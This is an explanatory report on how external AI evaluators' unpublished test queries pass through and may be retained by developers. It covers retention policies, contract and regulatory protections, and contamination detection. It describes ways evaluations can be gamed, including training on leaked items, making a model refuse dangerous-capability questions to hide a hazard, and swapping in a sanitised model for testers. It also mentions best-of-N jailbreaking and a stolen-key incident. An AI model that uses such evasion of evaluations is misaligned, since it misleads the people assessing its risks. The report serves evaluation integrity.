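# Keeping External Evaluators' Test Queries Confidential from AI Developers

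## What an evaluator sends and who can read it

Companies that build large AI models, called developers, often let outside organizations, called evaluators, test their models. A test might examine whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, or how well it reasons about unfamiliar puzzles. The developer usually runs the servers on which the model works. Some evaluators are government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025 according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026). Others are nonprofits such as METR, which measures how much substantial work a model can do by itself, or the makers of benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems used to compare models.

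Most leading models are closed, meaning that the developer keeps the weights (the numbers the model learned in training) private, because anyone who has them can run the model. Outsiders use the model through an API, an interface that receives text and files over the internet and returns the model's answers. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluators often get only this "black-box" access, which lets them send queries and study the replies but not look inside the model. So every test question passes through computers controlled by the company being tested.

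That matters because a test loses value once the test taker has seen it. Models learn from enormous collections of text, and if that text contains test items or close copies of them, a model can score well from memory. Researchers call this contamination. To guard against it, many evaluators keep a held-out test set, which they never publish. Unpublished items may still leak when evaluators send them through an API. *ARC-AGI-2*, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, has two held-out sets of 120 tasks each. One has been sent to commercial APIs, and the benchmark's makers call it "semi-private". Their technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), describes only the other set as theoretically free from leakage.

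### The path of one question

A hypothetical evaluator has 500 unpublished virology questions, written to test whether a model could help someone work with a dangerous pathogen. Each question is stored as plain text on the evaluator's computer, along with the correct answer. A script builds a request containing the question, instructions to the model, any attached files, some settings, and a credential that identifies the evaluator's account. The request doesn't need to include the answer, but a virologist who reads the question may be able to work it out.

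The script encrypts the request with TLS, the protocol that also protects online banking, before sending it, so an eavesdropper on the line sees scrambled data. The protection ends at the edge of the developer's network, where a machine has to decrypt the request before it can be processed. That machine may belong to another company. OpenAI, for example, uses the network company Cloudflare for this step at its US and European regional addresses. Once decrypted, question 212 is readable text again. Developers may re-encrypt it as it moves between their internal machines, but they hold those keys.

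Once the query arrives, a load balancer picks a server with spare capacity, and automated filters scan the text for signs of abuse. The server splits the text into short pieces, converts each piece into numbers, and runs the model on them to produce an answer. The answer returns by the same route, encrypted again over the public internet, and the evaluator's script compares it with the answer key. By then, the developer's machines have held both the question and the model's answer unencrypted.

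TLS hides an evaluator's queries from everyone except the two ends of the connection, and the developer can read them because it is one of those ends. Messaging apps can use end-to-end encryption, in which only the two phones hold the keys and the company in between passes on data it cannot read. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, an account of the company's own AI servers, explains that the hardware needs unencrypted access to a request to fulfil it, which rules out this kind of encryption.

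### What stays behind

A test question does little harm if the developer processes it without keeping a copy, but developers routinely log requests, which means writing them to storage. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or the company reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people. Some API features also need to store data to work. Uploaded files and any material that a customer puts into OpenAI's tool for running evaluations stay on the company's servers until the customer deletes them.

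Anthropic's retention periods are similar. The company deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days under its standard commercial terms, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, unless the customer uses a service with longer storage or one of several other exceptions applies. One exception covers sessions flagged by automated systems, whose contents the company may keep for up to two years, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*. Such systems look for content like questions about dangerous pathogens, so a hazardous-capability test is probably more likely than ordinary traffic to be kept longer.

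Customers can sometimes obtain zero data retention, a promise to store nothing after processing a request, with stated exceptions. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a recent version of this promise. In June 2026, however, Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention requirement for its most capable models, even for customers who had a zero data retention arrangement. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the company has since relaxed the rule and that enterprise customers can now keep prompts and responses on their own servers.

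Developers have separate rules for storing, reading and training on the queries they receive. Software does most of the reading. Anthropic uses automated safety systems to assess the data it retains from its most capable models, and its staff cannot open those conversations by default. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes a controlled process that lets a small set of approved reviewers open them, for example after an automated flag, with a tamper-proof record of each access. OpenAI has not trained on API data since March 2023 unless the customer opts in, and Anthropic promises never to train on retained data without express permission. Free services can offer less protection. Under Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024), the company used prompts from unpaid accounts to improve its products, and human reviewers could read them for that purpose.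 Google did not use or review paying customers' prompts for product improvement. An evaluator who ran a held-out test set on free quota under those terms would have let Google use and review it in this way, except in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, where the paid terms covered everyone.

All of this describes what the companies say they do. Outsiders generally can't check a promise not to log, as Apple points out, and a company can break one by accident. A new software version may log more than the old one did. An engineer troubleshooting a fault may turn on recording at the load balancer and capture thousands of requests, and an administrator with emergency access may copy live data while making a backup. Apple had a rival design to promote when it wrote this, but these are ordinary failures of server software, and they can affect an evaluator's traffic too.

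### Long tasks

In many tests now, the evaluator gives the model a computer with files, programs and a goal, and lets it work for hours as an agent instead of asking it single questions. How much of that environment reaches the developer depends on where the tools run. When a model uses Anthropic's tools for typing commands, editing text or operating a screen, the actions take place on the customer's machines, and Anthropic does not hold the files. But the model has to see what it is doing, so each document it opens and each result it gets back goes to the developer's servers in the next request. Someone with all the requests could reconstruct everything the model looked at. A scoring program in a folder that the model never opened would stay private.

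An evaluator loses this partial protection by choosing Anthropic's more convenient options. Anthropic also offers to run the code itself, in which case it may keep the data from that workspace for up to 30 days. Its managed agent service stores full session transcripts until the customer deletes them, unless the customer hosts the service.

### What there is to hide

The test items are the most obvious thing to keep secret, and for a benchmark maker they are also the most expensive secret to replace. *ARC Prize Verified*, the testing policy of the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit behind *ARC-AGI*, states that "the test taker must not know what the test will be."

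Keeping the scoring method confidential can matter as much as keeping the queries confidential. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025), the fullest treatment of the evaluator's side of the problem, uses the example of a classifier, a program that sorts cases into positives and negatives. If the developer learns that the evaluator will report only the true positive rate, the share of real positives that the program catches, it could score 100 percent with a useless program that labels everything positive. The scoring method stays on the evaluator's computer if a script there marks the answers. If the evaluator instead asks a second model to grade them through the same developer's API, the marking instructions are sent to the developer too.

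In an agentic test, the evaluator also sends the test environment, such as a fake company network, a planted password, or a trap that shows whether the model will cheat. Building an environment can take far longer than writing a question, and a developer who has seen the trap can train the model to avoid it.

Early findings can leak even if the evaluator sends them to no one, because the developer's servers produce the answers being graded. Anyone with the 500 answers and some knowledge of virology can estimate the score before the evaluator publishes it.

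Finally, some test content is itself dangerous or secret. An evaluation of whether a model can help with cyberattacks or weapons may draw on material that a government would not want on a company's servers, where the developer or anyone who broke into its logs could read it. A leak of this material would be a security incident even if it never affected a benchmark score.

### What a developer could do with it

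The most likely harm is that a developer trains on the test questions by accident. An engineer might save a batch of logs to fix a fault, and months later a colleague collecting realistic prompts for training might find the batch and add it. The next model would then be trained on the 500 questions, and its score would rise even if it had learned no other virology. According to Bucknall and colleagues, this risk is why OpenAI's o3 model was tested only on the semi-private *ARC-AGI* tasks and never on the fully private ones. ARC Prize Foundation now requires zero data retention from every provider it tests, but concedes that its tasks may still leak a little over time. To detect leaks, it monitors the gap between scores on public and semi-private tasks. Models have had ample opportunity to learn the public tasks, so if the gap narrows, they may be learning the semi-private ones too.

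A developer who knows the questions can deliberately train the model on them, or on similar ones, and raise its score without improving the ability the score is supposed to measure. In tests for dangerous capabilities, the developer would instead want a low score, and could get one by training the model to refuse such questions or answer them badly. The model would still have the underlying knowledge, so the low score would hide a hazard.

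A developer could also recognise the tester and serve it a different model from the one customers use. Bucknall and colleagues see a commercial motive for this, since the version customers like best may not be the one that does best in an audit. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) also warns that a remote party could substitute a simplified or sanitised model during the test.

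Bucknall and colleagues cite Volkswagen as a precedent. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of fitting cars with software that detected emissions tests. The software monitored steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure, inputs that matched the parameters of the federal test procedure. When the readings did not fit the pattern of a test, the software made the emission controls less effective. The test procedure was public, and Bucknall and colleagues suggest that Volkswagen's engineers could not have written software that recognised the test so precisely if they had known the procedure in less detail.

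The analogy has a limit, which the authors acknowledge. Volkswagen needed a detector because its cars were in other people's hands. An AI developer controls the system throughout and usually knows that a test is under way, because it arranged the access and can see the account name. If the evaluator tests under its own name, hiding the text of the queries would not stop the developer from swapping in a different version, so the evaluator needs some proof of which version answered. Keeping the text confidential does matter if the evaluator uses an ordinary customer account, since the questions themselves may reveal the test, much as the steering wheel did for Volkswagen.

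The least harmful way for a developer to use the queries is to prepare a reply. A developer that reads them during the test can have a rebuttal or a fix ready on the day the results appear. ARC Prize Foundation does not let sponsors delay publication, but it allows itself up to 30 days after a new model's release, and a developer with logs could use that time to prepare without an embargo. This is partly useful, because real flaws get fixed sooner. But it is misleading if the developer patches only the examples it saw and then calls the findings out of date.

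Nobody outside the companies can say how common any of this is. Bucknall and colleagues argue from incentives and the example of a car maker, and do not cite a developer that misused an evaluator's queries. The case for concern is that developers have the opportunity to misuse queries and the evaluator would have little chance of finding out.

### When both sides have something to hide

Most security work on outside testing focuses on protecting the developer's assets rather than the evaluator's queries. Hurel and colleagues, whose study Google supported, sort the risks of giving evaluators access into seven categories, including model theft, tampering and stolen credentials, based on what the developer could lose. Tlaie and Farrell discuss input privacy, which means keeping an input hidden from the party whose computer processes it, but they mainly consider the developer's model and training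 data as inputs. Bargaining power helps explain this focus. Bucknall and colleagues observe that developers submit to these tests voluntarily and can withdraw if they dislike the terms.

Their own paper treats the two sides' secrets as one problem and defines it with sets. Call the model's owner M and the evaluator E. I_M is all the information that M has, and I_E is all that E has; the two may overlap. Each side has a private set, P_M within I_M and P_E within I_E, which it wants to keep from the other, so that P_M ∩ I_E = ∅ and P_E ∩ I_M = ∅. Each side also has a set of things that it requires from the other for the test to go ahead: R_M, drawn from I_E, and R_E, drawn from I_M. There are then two ways to collide:

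- P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅: the evaluator requires something that the owner wants to keep private.
- P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅: the owner requires something that the evaluator wants to keep private.

Either one is a privacy problem, and both together are a mutual privacy problem. (The paper's explanation of the first line in words swaps the parties, but the sets show the intended meaning.) "Information" here covers facts, access to a model or a dataset, and assurances, such as proof that the other side is following the rules.

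In the virology test, the evaluator's private set P_E contains the 500 questions and the answer key. The evaluator wants to know the most the model could do if misused, and the public version refuses many of the questions, so the required set R_E includes access to a version without safeguards. The first conflict arises because the developer would rather nobody outside had that version, which puts the same access in P_M.

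Now suppose the developer agrees, on condition that it gets proof the tester is keeping to the agreed topics and not using the unguarded model to work out an actual recipe. This condition is reasonable, and more so the more dangerous the version it hands over. The obvious proof is the full record of what the tester typed. If the developer insists on that, R_M and P_E both contain the 500 questions, which is the second collision.

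The developer wants assurance of the evaluator's good conduct and doesn't need the questions themselves. Bucknall and colleagues write that model owners may have no explicit need to see the test data, but may watch anyway to keep testers within bounds. If the evaluator could prove good conduct in a way that the developer trusted and that did not reveal the questions, R_M would shrink to that proof alone, and P_E ∩ R_M would be empty. An ordinary API offers no such proof. It gives the developer the questions whether or not the developer asked for them, so the evaluator can only hope that P_E ∩ I_M is still empty when the test is over.

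There are five main views on whether and how to keep an evaluator's queries from the developer. The first is that contracts are enough, because the law and the developer's reputation back its central promise of zero data retention. The second is that developers must be able to inspect all traffic, including an evaluator's, because attackers will look for a channel that nobody monitors. The third is that the evaluator should host the model, so that the queries never leave its machines. A fourth group proposes secure enclaves, protected parts of a processor that the machine's operator cannot read, to hide each side's secrets from the other. The fifth and most ambitious proposal is to encrypt the queries so that the model can compute on them without anyone decrypting them.

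## The view that contracts and zero data retention are enough

An evaluator who relies on a contract sends its queries to the developer's servers, and the developer promises in writing not to keep them. Neither side needs special hardware, and the developer does not have to share its weights. The arrangement works with any closed model of any size from the day it is released, and the evaluator can sue if the developer breaks the contract. Most outside testing probably relies on some version of this arrangement. Bucknall and colleagues found that evaluators commonly use an API that the developer hosts. Evaluators who do so have only the developer's promise to protect their queries.

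Developers describe these protections as well established. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company offered "zero-data retention where needed" to the outside teams that tested GPT-5, along with early versions of the model and versions with fewer safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) says that zero-logging protocols and "rigorous contractual safeguards have long kept external test prompts confidential." Neither company gives evidence that outsiders could check, and Google DeepMind was announcing a technical alternative, which it calls a major step forward. Still, nobody has publicly shown that either company broke such a promise to an evaluator.

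Developers also have a commercial reason to keep the promise, because they sell it to customers much bigger than evaluators. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that banks, hospitals and law firms had trouble using Anthropic's newest models while the company insisted on keeping their data. A slightly better benchmark score would hardly justify secretly logging an evaluator's questions, since a developer caught doing so would give all of those customers a reason to leave.

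### What the promise covers

Zero data retention (ZDR) is a promise about storage. Anthropic promises not to store prompts or responses "at rest", meaning on disks or in other lasting storage, after the API has returned its answer. The promise doesn't cover text that passes through a server's working memory.

The evaluator has to apply for zero data retention (ZDR) before sending question 212 of the virology test. OpenAI approves customers in advance and lets them choose the setting for a whole organization or a single project. It also offers a weaker option, Modified Abuse Monitoring, which keeps customer content out of the abuse logs but leaves the API's storage features available. Anthropic approves each organization separately, so if the evaluator opens a second organization account for a new project, the ordinary retention rules apply there until Anthropic changes them. The evaluator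 can look up the retention period in its account settings.

The request still takes the same route, and question 212 is readable text on the developer's servers while the model answers it. The developer would normally log the question and answer afterwards, but under zero data retention it does not.

Some data remains after a request even under ZDR. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, the programs that label traffic as harmful or harmless. These results would not contain the virology questions, but they could show that one account sent several hundred requests about dangerous biology in an afternoon. A reader would then know that a test had taken place and what it was about. If the evaluator asks for answers in a fixed format, Anthropic also stores the definition of that format for up to 24 hours after its last use. It does the same for strictly defined tools, whose descriptions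 may reveal part of the environment in an agentic test.

Both companies make exceptions for illegal content. OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, because US law obliges it to report them, and staff review those images by hand. A text-only virology test would never trigger this exception. Anthropic's exception is wider, as it stores nothing "except where needed to comply with law or combat misuse or harm." This is a problem for anyone testing dangerous capabilities, since 500 questions about pathogens look a lot like misuse. An evaluator running such a test would want Anthropic to confirm in writing that it doesn't count as misuse or harm.

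The evaluator can also lose this protection by mistake. Anthropic's ZDR doesn't cover the web console where researchers try out prompts, or several features of the API. Anthropic keeps uploaded files until the customer deletes them or they expire. It keeps jobs sent through the batch service, which queues many requests to process later, for 29 days. Anthropic warns ZDR customers not to rely on the API to block these features. A researcher who wants to run all 500 questions overnight might well submit them as a batch, and Anthropic would then hold the whole test set for that long without breaking any promise. For customers with health data, the same API blocks requests that use an excluded feature, so a stricter design is possible.

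Test queries can also leak when a model searches the web. Anthropic's promise does not bind the websites a model visits during a task, and the sites' owners may record the addresses it requests. If an evaluator's agent types part of a question into a search box, it sends that part to a company the evaluator has no contract with.

### The terms in December 2026

The protection available depends on the model as well as the company. By default, Anthropic keeps data from its most capable models, which it calls Covered Models, for 30 days.

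| Route to the model | What the company stores | Conditions and exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API with ZDR | No prompts or responses | Prior approval; images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material |
| Anthropic API with ZDR, models that are not Covered Models | Safety classifier results, but no prompts or responses | Approval for each organization; legal duties; misuse; excluded features |
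| Anthropic API, Covered Models (Fable and Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2) | Prompts and responses for at least 30 days | Temporary ZDR for some Fable customers; separate safeguards that store the data with the customer |
| Amazon Bedrock with retention set to "none" | No prompts or responses | The service refuses calls to models that require retention |

Amazon Bedrock rents out models from several developers, and customers control its data retention setting, according to AWS's *Data retention*. Isaac and colleagues mention zero-logging protocols for Google but do not give the terms of those protocols.

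Anthropic's *Covered Models* limits the temporary offer for Fable to eligible customers' "own internal business applications", which does not obviously cover a test whose results the evaluator means to publish. Anthropic can change or withdraw the offer at any time. It can also authorize ZDR for a Covered Model case by case, which may be more realistic for an evaluator with a formal testing agreement.

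### What a court could not reach

A 2025 court order showed why it matters whether a developer deletes data after a month or never stores it. In a copyright suit brought by The New York Times and other publishers, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI on 13 May to "preserve and segregate all output log data", according to the company's formal objection, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025). OpenAI argued that the order overrode the privacy choices of hundreds of millions of users. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that in June the district judge turned down OpenAI's request to reconsider.

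The order applied to ordinary API customers as well as ChatGPT users. If the evaluator had sent its 500 questions through a standard API account on 1 June 2025, OpenAI would normally have deleted them from its logs by about 1 July. Under the order, it would have had to keep them in a separate store indefinitely. OpenAI says in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) that customers with ZDR were unaffected because it had never stored their prompts or answers.

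OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025 under the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). The company still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data on requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. A month later, OpenAI wrote that it was holding user data from April to September and that only a small legal and security team could access it. OpenAI could therefore have kept an American evaluator's questions from that June long after the promised 30 days.

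Courts can also order a company to hand over data it stores. In the same case, the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million de-identified ChatGPT logs, and in December 2025 she refused to reconsider, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). The order covered ChatGPT conversations, not API traffic, but a government that puts classified material into a test would not want to rely on that distinction.

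The episode is the best evidence for ZDR, although it tested only one part of the promise. A locked legal archive is an unlikely source of training data, so the order probably did little to contaminate benchmarks. The claim that ZDR customers had no data to preserve also comes from OpenAI itself.

### Who writes the contract

A contract protects an evaluator only if it contains the right terms, and evaluators have little power to demand them from developers who can walk away. Charnock and colleagues find that outside evaluators often get limited access, time and information, so they must weigh confidentiality against other things they need to ask for.

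OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers, and nearly all of the obligations in them fall on the tester, who must keep OpenAI's information secret and get written approval before publishing. Confidential information includes the tester's own "work product" and the terms of the agreement, so testers may not be free to say what OpenAI promised about their queries. One clause covers cases in which OpenAI "licenses back" the right to use the work product for research, which implies that OpenAI owns it under some of these contracts. The excerpts leave out the definitions that would determine whether the work product includes the test questions.

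OpenAI chose these excerpts to show what testers agree to, and none of them specifies what OpenAI may do with the queries. The excerpts are only illustrations, though, and the full contracts may well protect queries too. One passage uses the neutral terms "Disclosing Party" and "Receiving Party", which could cover an evaluator's questions as easily as a developer's plans.

Large customers have more influence than evaluators. Anthropic relaxed its 30-day rule after talking to more than 100 enterprise customers, according to Willing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that ARC Prize Foundation had already declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because of the rule, but when a nonprofit refuses to test a model, the main effect is that it has no result to publish. Evaluators get the privacy terms that developers write for banks, which can be good but don't always fit a test.

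### What European rules add

Regulation can give evaluators terms they could not get by negotiating. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for companies that make general-purpose AI models. In Appendix 3.5, companies that sign the code promise not to undermine outside evaluations by "storing and/or analysing inputs and/or outputs from test runs" unless the evaluators have given "express permission".

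This goes further than ZDR. A developer with a ZDR agreement may still scan a query while processing it and keep the resulting safety label. Read literally, the code requires the evaluator's permission for any analysis, including an automatic check for misuse. A developer could answer that the sentence forbids only analysis that undermines the test, which a safety filter does not do, and the text supports either reading. An evaluator and a developer can avoid this dispute by writing down which automatic checks the evaluator permits.

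The provision is narrow because it belongs to an appendix on independent evaluations of systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. It would cover the virology test but probably not a benchmark of abstract puzzles. A company may also skip outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it looks for a qualified evaluator and can't find one.

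Companies can choose whether to sign the code. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says signatories get a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a company that follows the code is obeying the EU's AI Act. But according to the code's text, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A company that signs and then logs an evaluator's queries has broken a public commitment and weakened its case with the regulator, but it has not automatically broken the law. The European Commission could not take any enforcement action in this area until 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), so nobody yet knows how strictly it will treat such a case.

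The Commission has given itself a stronger right. The AI Act allows it to evaluate models, appoint independent experts to do so, and fine companies that refuse access (European Commission, *Article 92*). Under Article 2(3) of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it may also require the company to "disable any logging measures" that could record its access, to the extent needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. This is binding law, but it applies only to the Commission's own evaluations, so METR or a benchmark maker testing on its own account cannot invoke it. Even the Commission would still have to check whether the company had turned the logging off.

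### Checking that nothing was kept

To prove that a developer has kept no copy of a question, an auditor would have to check everywhere a copy could be. The auditor could find the logging settings correct on a hundred servers and miss a crash report on another machine that contained a test question in full. The retention period in the evaluator's account settings shows what the developer has configured, not whether its machines have kept copies. Bucknall and colleagues doubted in 2025 that anyone outside a company could verify its ZDR policy, and developers have since done little to help outsiders check. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, written in 2026, notes that neither company had published an independent audit of the new systems it plans to use to combine ZDR with safety monitoring.

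This weakens the threat of a lawsuit. Suppose a leaked test set would cost a developer $10 million in damages, but evaluators would discover only one leak in a hundred. The expected penalty is then $100,000, which is small next to the value of a good result at a major launch. Accidents, such as an engineer recording traffic to trace a fault, are even harder to deter because the people involved don't know they are breaking a contract. An evaluator who suspects a leak also has very little evidence to show a court, because the main symptom is a higher score, which a better model would also produce.

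ARC Prize Foundation has the most detailed public policy for working under these conditions. Its *Official Testing Policy* divides the foundation's tasks into two tiers, public and private. Anyone can download the public tasks. The private tier contains a semi-private set and a fully private set. The foundation sends the semi-private set to commercial APIs. It uses the fully private set, which only a few trusted parties can access, to rank entries in its prize competition.

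Besides requiring zero data retention from every provider, the foundation signs confidentiality agreements where they apply and works with the providers' staff to prevent accidental storage. It tests only some models, partly to limit how often it sends the tasks out, and it keeps web search switched off so that semi-private tasks cannot leak through it. A company that sells access to its own model must earn more than $10 million a month, on the theory that a business with so many customers needs a model that is good at more than benchmarks. If the foundation believes that someone has targeted its hidden tasks, it can remove the result, announce the removal publicly, and ban the offender permanently.

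Since some leakage may happen anyway, the foundation releases a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year. Between releases, it checks whether the gap between public and semi-private scores is narrowing.

A simple model shows how much the gap can reveal. Suppose the two sets are equally hard, and an AI model can solve a share *a* of unfamiliar tasks. If it has memorised a share *m* of a set and always gets those tasks right, its score on that set is *m* + (1 − *m*)*a*. The gap between its two scores is then (1 − *a*) times the difference between the memorised shares. The figures below are invented.

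| | Unfamiliar tasks solved | Public tasks memorised | Semi-private tasks memorised | Public score | Semi-private score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| This year's model | 50% | 40% | 0% | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| Next year's model, if it is better | 75% | 40% | 0% | 85% | 75% | 10 points |
| Next year's model, if the tasks leaked | 50% | 70% | 50% | 85% | 75% | 10 points |

The foundation would see only the two scores and the gap between them, which are the same in the last two rows. But one of these models has improved a great deal, while the other is no better at unfamiliar tasks and has only memorised more answers, including those to half of the secret test. Mixtures of improvement and memorisation fit the scores equally well, because there are two measurements and three unknown quantities. The gap also has to shrink as models approach a perfect score, whether or not anything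 has leaked.

In practice, the gap between public and semi-private scores is harder to interpret. The semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2 has 120 tasks, so a score of 75 percent has a standard error of about four points, and chance alone can move the gap by several points. The public tasks of ARC-AGI-3 are harder than the semi-private ones, so the foundation expects the semi-private score to be higher. A leak of semi-private tasks would then widen the gap instead of narrowing it.

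The foundation also publishes numerical limits on the gap, but for a different purpose. When outsiders submit open-source systems for verification, it accepts a new score only if the public and semi-private results are within 10 percentage points of each other on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 on ARC-AGI-3. These limits catch a system that its makers have tuned to the public tasks, but a system that had seen both sets would pass easily.

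Testing both models on new tasks of the same difficulty would show whether their scores were inflated. In the invented example, the better model would solve about 75 percent of the new tasks and the other about 50 percent. The foundation's yearly releases don't quite provide this comparison, because each version differs from the last. ARC-AGI-3, for instance, uses interactive games, while earlier versions used fixed puzzles. A new version gives the foundation a clean test for the next set of models, but it doesn't show whether last year's scores were inflated.

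### How defenders of contracts reply

Defenders of this view can point out that people often rely on promises of confidentiality they can't verify. A client can't check that a law firm has shredded a file, and OpenAI can't watch everything a tester does with the secrets it receives. Systematic logging in breach of contract would also involve many employees, any of whom might expose it. This is a good answer to the fear of organized deception but a weaker one to the fear of accidents, which need only one careless person and may never be noticed. Developers also don't rely on promises to protect their own most valuable secret, the model weights, which they keep on their own servers rather than send to evaluators under a confidentiality agreement.

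Careful drafting can address some of the other weaknesses. Willing lists questions a business should ask about any offer of zero retention, including whether it covers metadata and safety signals as well as prompts, whether any person can read the content, and who holds the encryption keys. An evaluator could add a list of permitted API features, a duty to report accidental logging, and the express permissions the European code calls for. None of these terms would let the evaluator see whether data had been deleted, but a duty to report gives an honest company a reason to tell the evaluator about its mistakes.

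The most practical reply is that evaluators have to test new models now, with whatever protection is available. Google's double-blind pilot used a Gemini Flash Lite model, not the company's largest. An evaluator who waited for a technical guarantee on every leading model would publish nothing while millions of people were already using them. This argument is persuasive for a benchmark whose makers replace it every year, because a leak spoils tasks they would soon have retired.

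This view is less persuasive when the evaluator can't replace the material or can't let anyone else see it. ARC Prize Foundation accepts contracts and zero data retention for its semi-private tasks, but it does not send its fully private set to commercial APIs, regardless of what the providers promise.

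## The view that developers must be able to inspect the traffic

A developer that keeps no record of its traffic protects evaluators' questions but loses one way to find out who is misusing its models. In 2026, Anthropic decided that this loss was too great for its most capable models, and its new rule requiring data logs for them has no general exception for evaluators. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI also says it needs some context over time to detect risks, but believes it can get this without keeping customers' prompts.

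### Anthropic's rule of June 2026

The rule took effect on 9 June 2026 and first covered Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are two configurations of the same model. According to Anthropic's system card, the document describing its tests of the model, Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block high-risk tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to a small number of trusted partners. Anthropic keeps prompts and responses from both for 30 days on every platform that offers them, and it applies the same terms to later models that it designates as Covered Models.

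Most customers noticed no change, because Anthropic already kept their data. The rule affected organizations with zero data retention, including those that reach Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. They could use the new models only in a workspace (a separately configured part of their account) where they had turned retention on. Their other workspaces kept zero retention. An evaluator could therefore keep sending its 500 virology questions to an older Claude model with nothing stored, but would have to let Anthropic store the questions to test Fable 5.

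Anthropic's main reason is that some attacks only become visible across many requests. Its example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets past the safeguards. A filter that checks each variation separately may miss the attack, which would be obvious to anyone looking at the whole series. State espionage and data extortion can also be broken into many small tasks that look like ordinary work.

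The other reason for developers to inspect traffic is that accounts can be stolen. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some attempted misuse involved credentials stolen from business customers. The thief's requests appear to come from a respectable company, so a developer can recognise them only if it knows how that company normally behaves. The most sophisticated misuse is also spread over several sessions and accounts, which, Anthropic argues, is why it cannot scan each exchange and discard it immediately.

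The rule came with limits on human access. Only a few approved reviewers can open stored conversations, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. Anthropic described the design in a white paper, *Security and Privacy Design of Anthropic Retention and Review*, according to JetStream Security's *AI Advisory*. JetStream Security adds that the reviewers' tools prevent them from exporting or downloading flagged data. These limits should make it much harder for an engineer who wants realistic training prompts to get an evaluator's questions from the stored conversations than from an ordinary server log.

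Anthropic still seems free to use the data it retains to improve its safety filters. Its launch announcement, quoted in *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, a forum thread started by lebovic, promised not to use the data to train new Claude models "or for any non-safety-related purpose". If Anthropic tuned a filter on the 500 virology questions, the next public model might refuse those questions and still answer similar ones, so its test score would overstate its protection. The company also keeps flagged material for longer than 30 days, and *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* points out that neither developer has published its criteria for judging something unsafe.

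In its risk report covering February to July 2026, published on 14 August (rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026), Anthropic predicted that customers used to zero retention would dislike the rule, and that the rule could hurt its business if rivals did not adopt the same policy. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* quotes the passage. The safety motive is probably sincere, because a company that wanted the data for commercial reasons would be unlikely to choose a policy that drove away banks and law firms. That doesn't show that the data had to sit on Anthropic's own servers, and the company itself soon began designing a version in which customers store it.

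### Why evaluators are a hard case

An outside test of dangerous capabilities looks much like an attack. A virology evaluator sends hundreds of questions about pathogens from one account. If it is also testing the safeguards, it rewords refused questions and tries again, as a best-of-N attacker does. The developer can tell an evaluator from an attacker by knowing who is asking and what they agreed to test, but not from the questions alone.

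The evaluator also often needs a version of the model that would be dangerous for others to have, because safeguards on the public version can make a capability test nearly meaningless. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Vals AI, which tests models on economically useful work, reported that Fable 5 refused almost all of its biology and cybersecurity questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93 percent when a weaker Claude model answered the questions it refused, and 56 percent when Vals counted refusals as failures. Neither figure measures Fable 5's knowledge. To measure that, an evaluator has to use something like Mythos 5, with the filters off.

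An account with that kind of access is worth stealing. Anthropic had a related incident in the spring of 2026, involving contractors rather than evaluators. A few people at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, the credential that identifies an account, and used models outside their assigned work. One was Mythos Preview, among the company's most capable models at the time. They could reach it this way for about two weeks with no filter blocking dangerous biology, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

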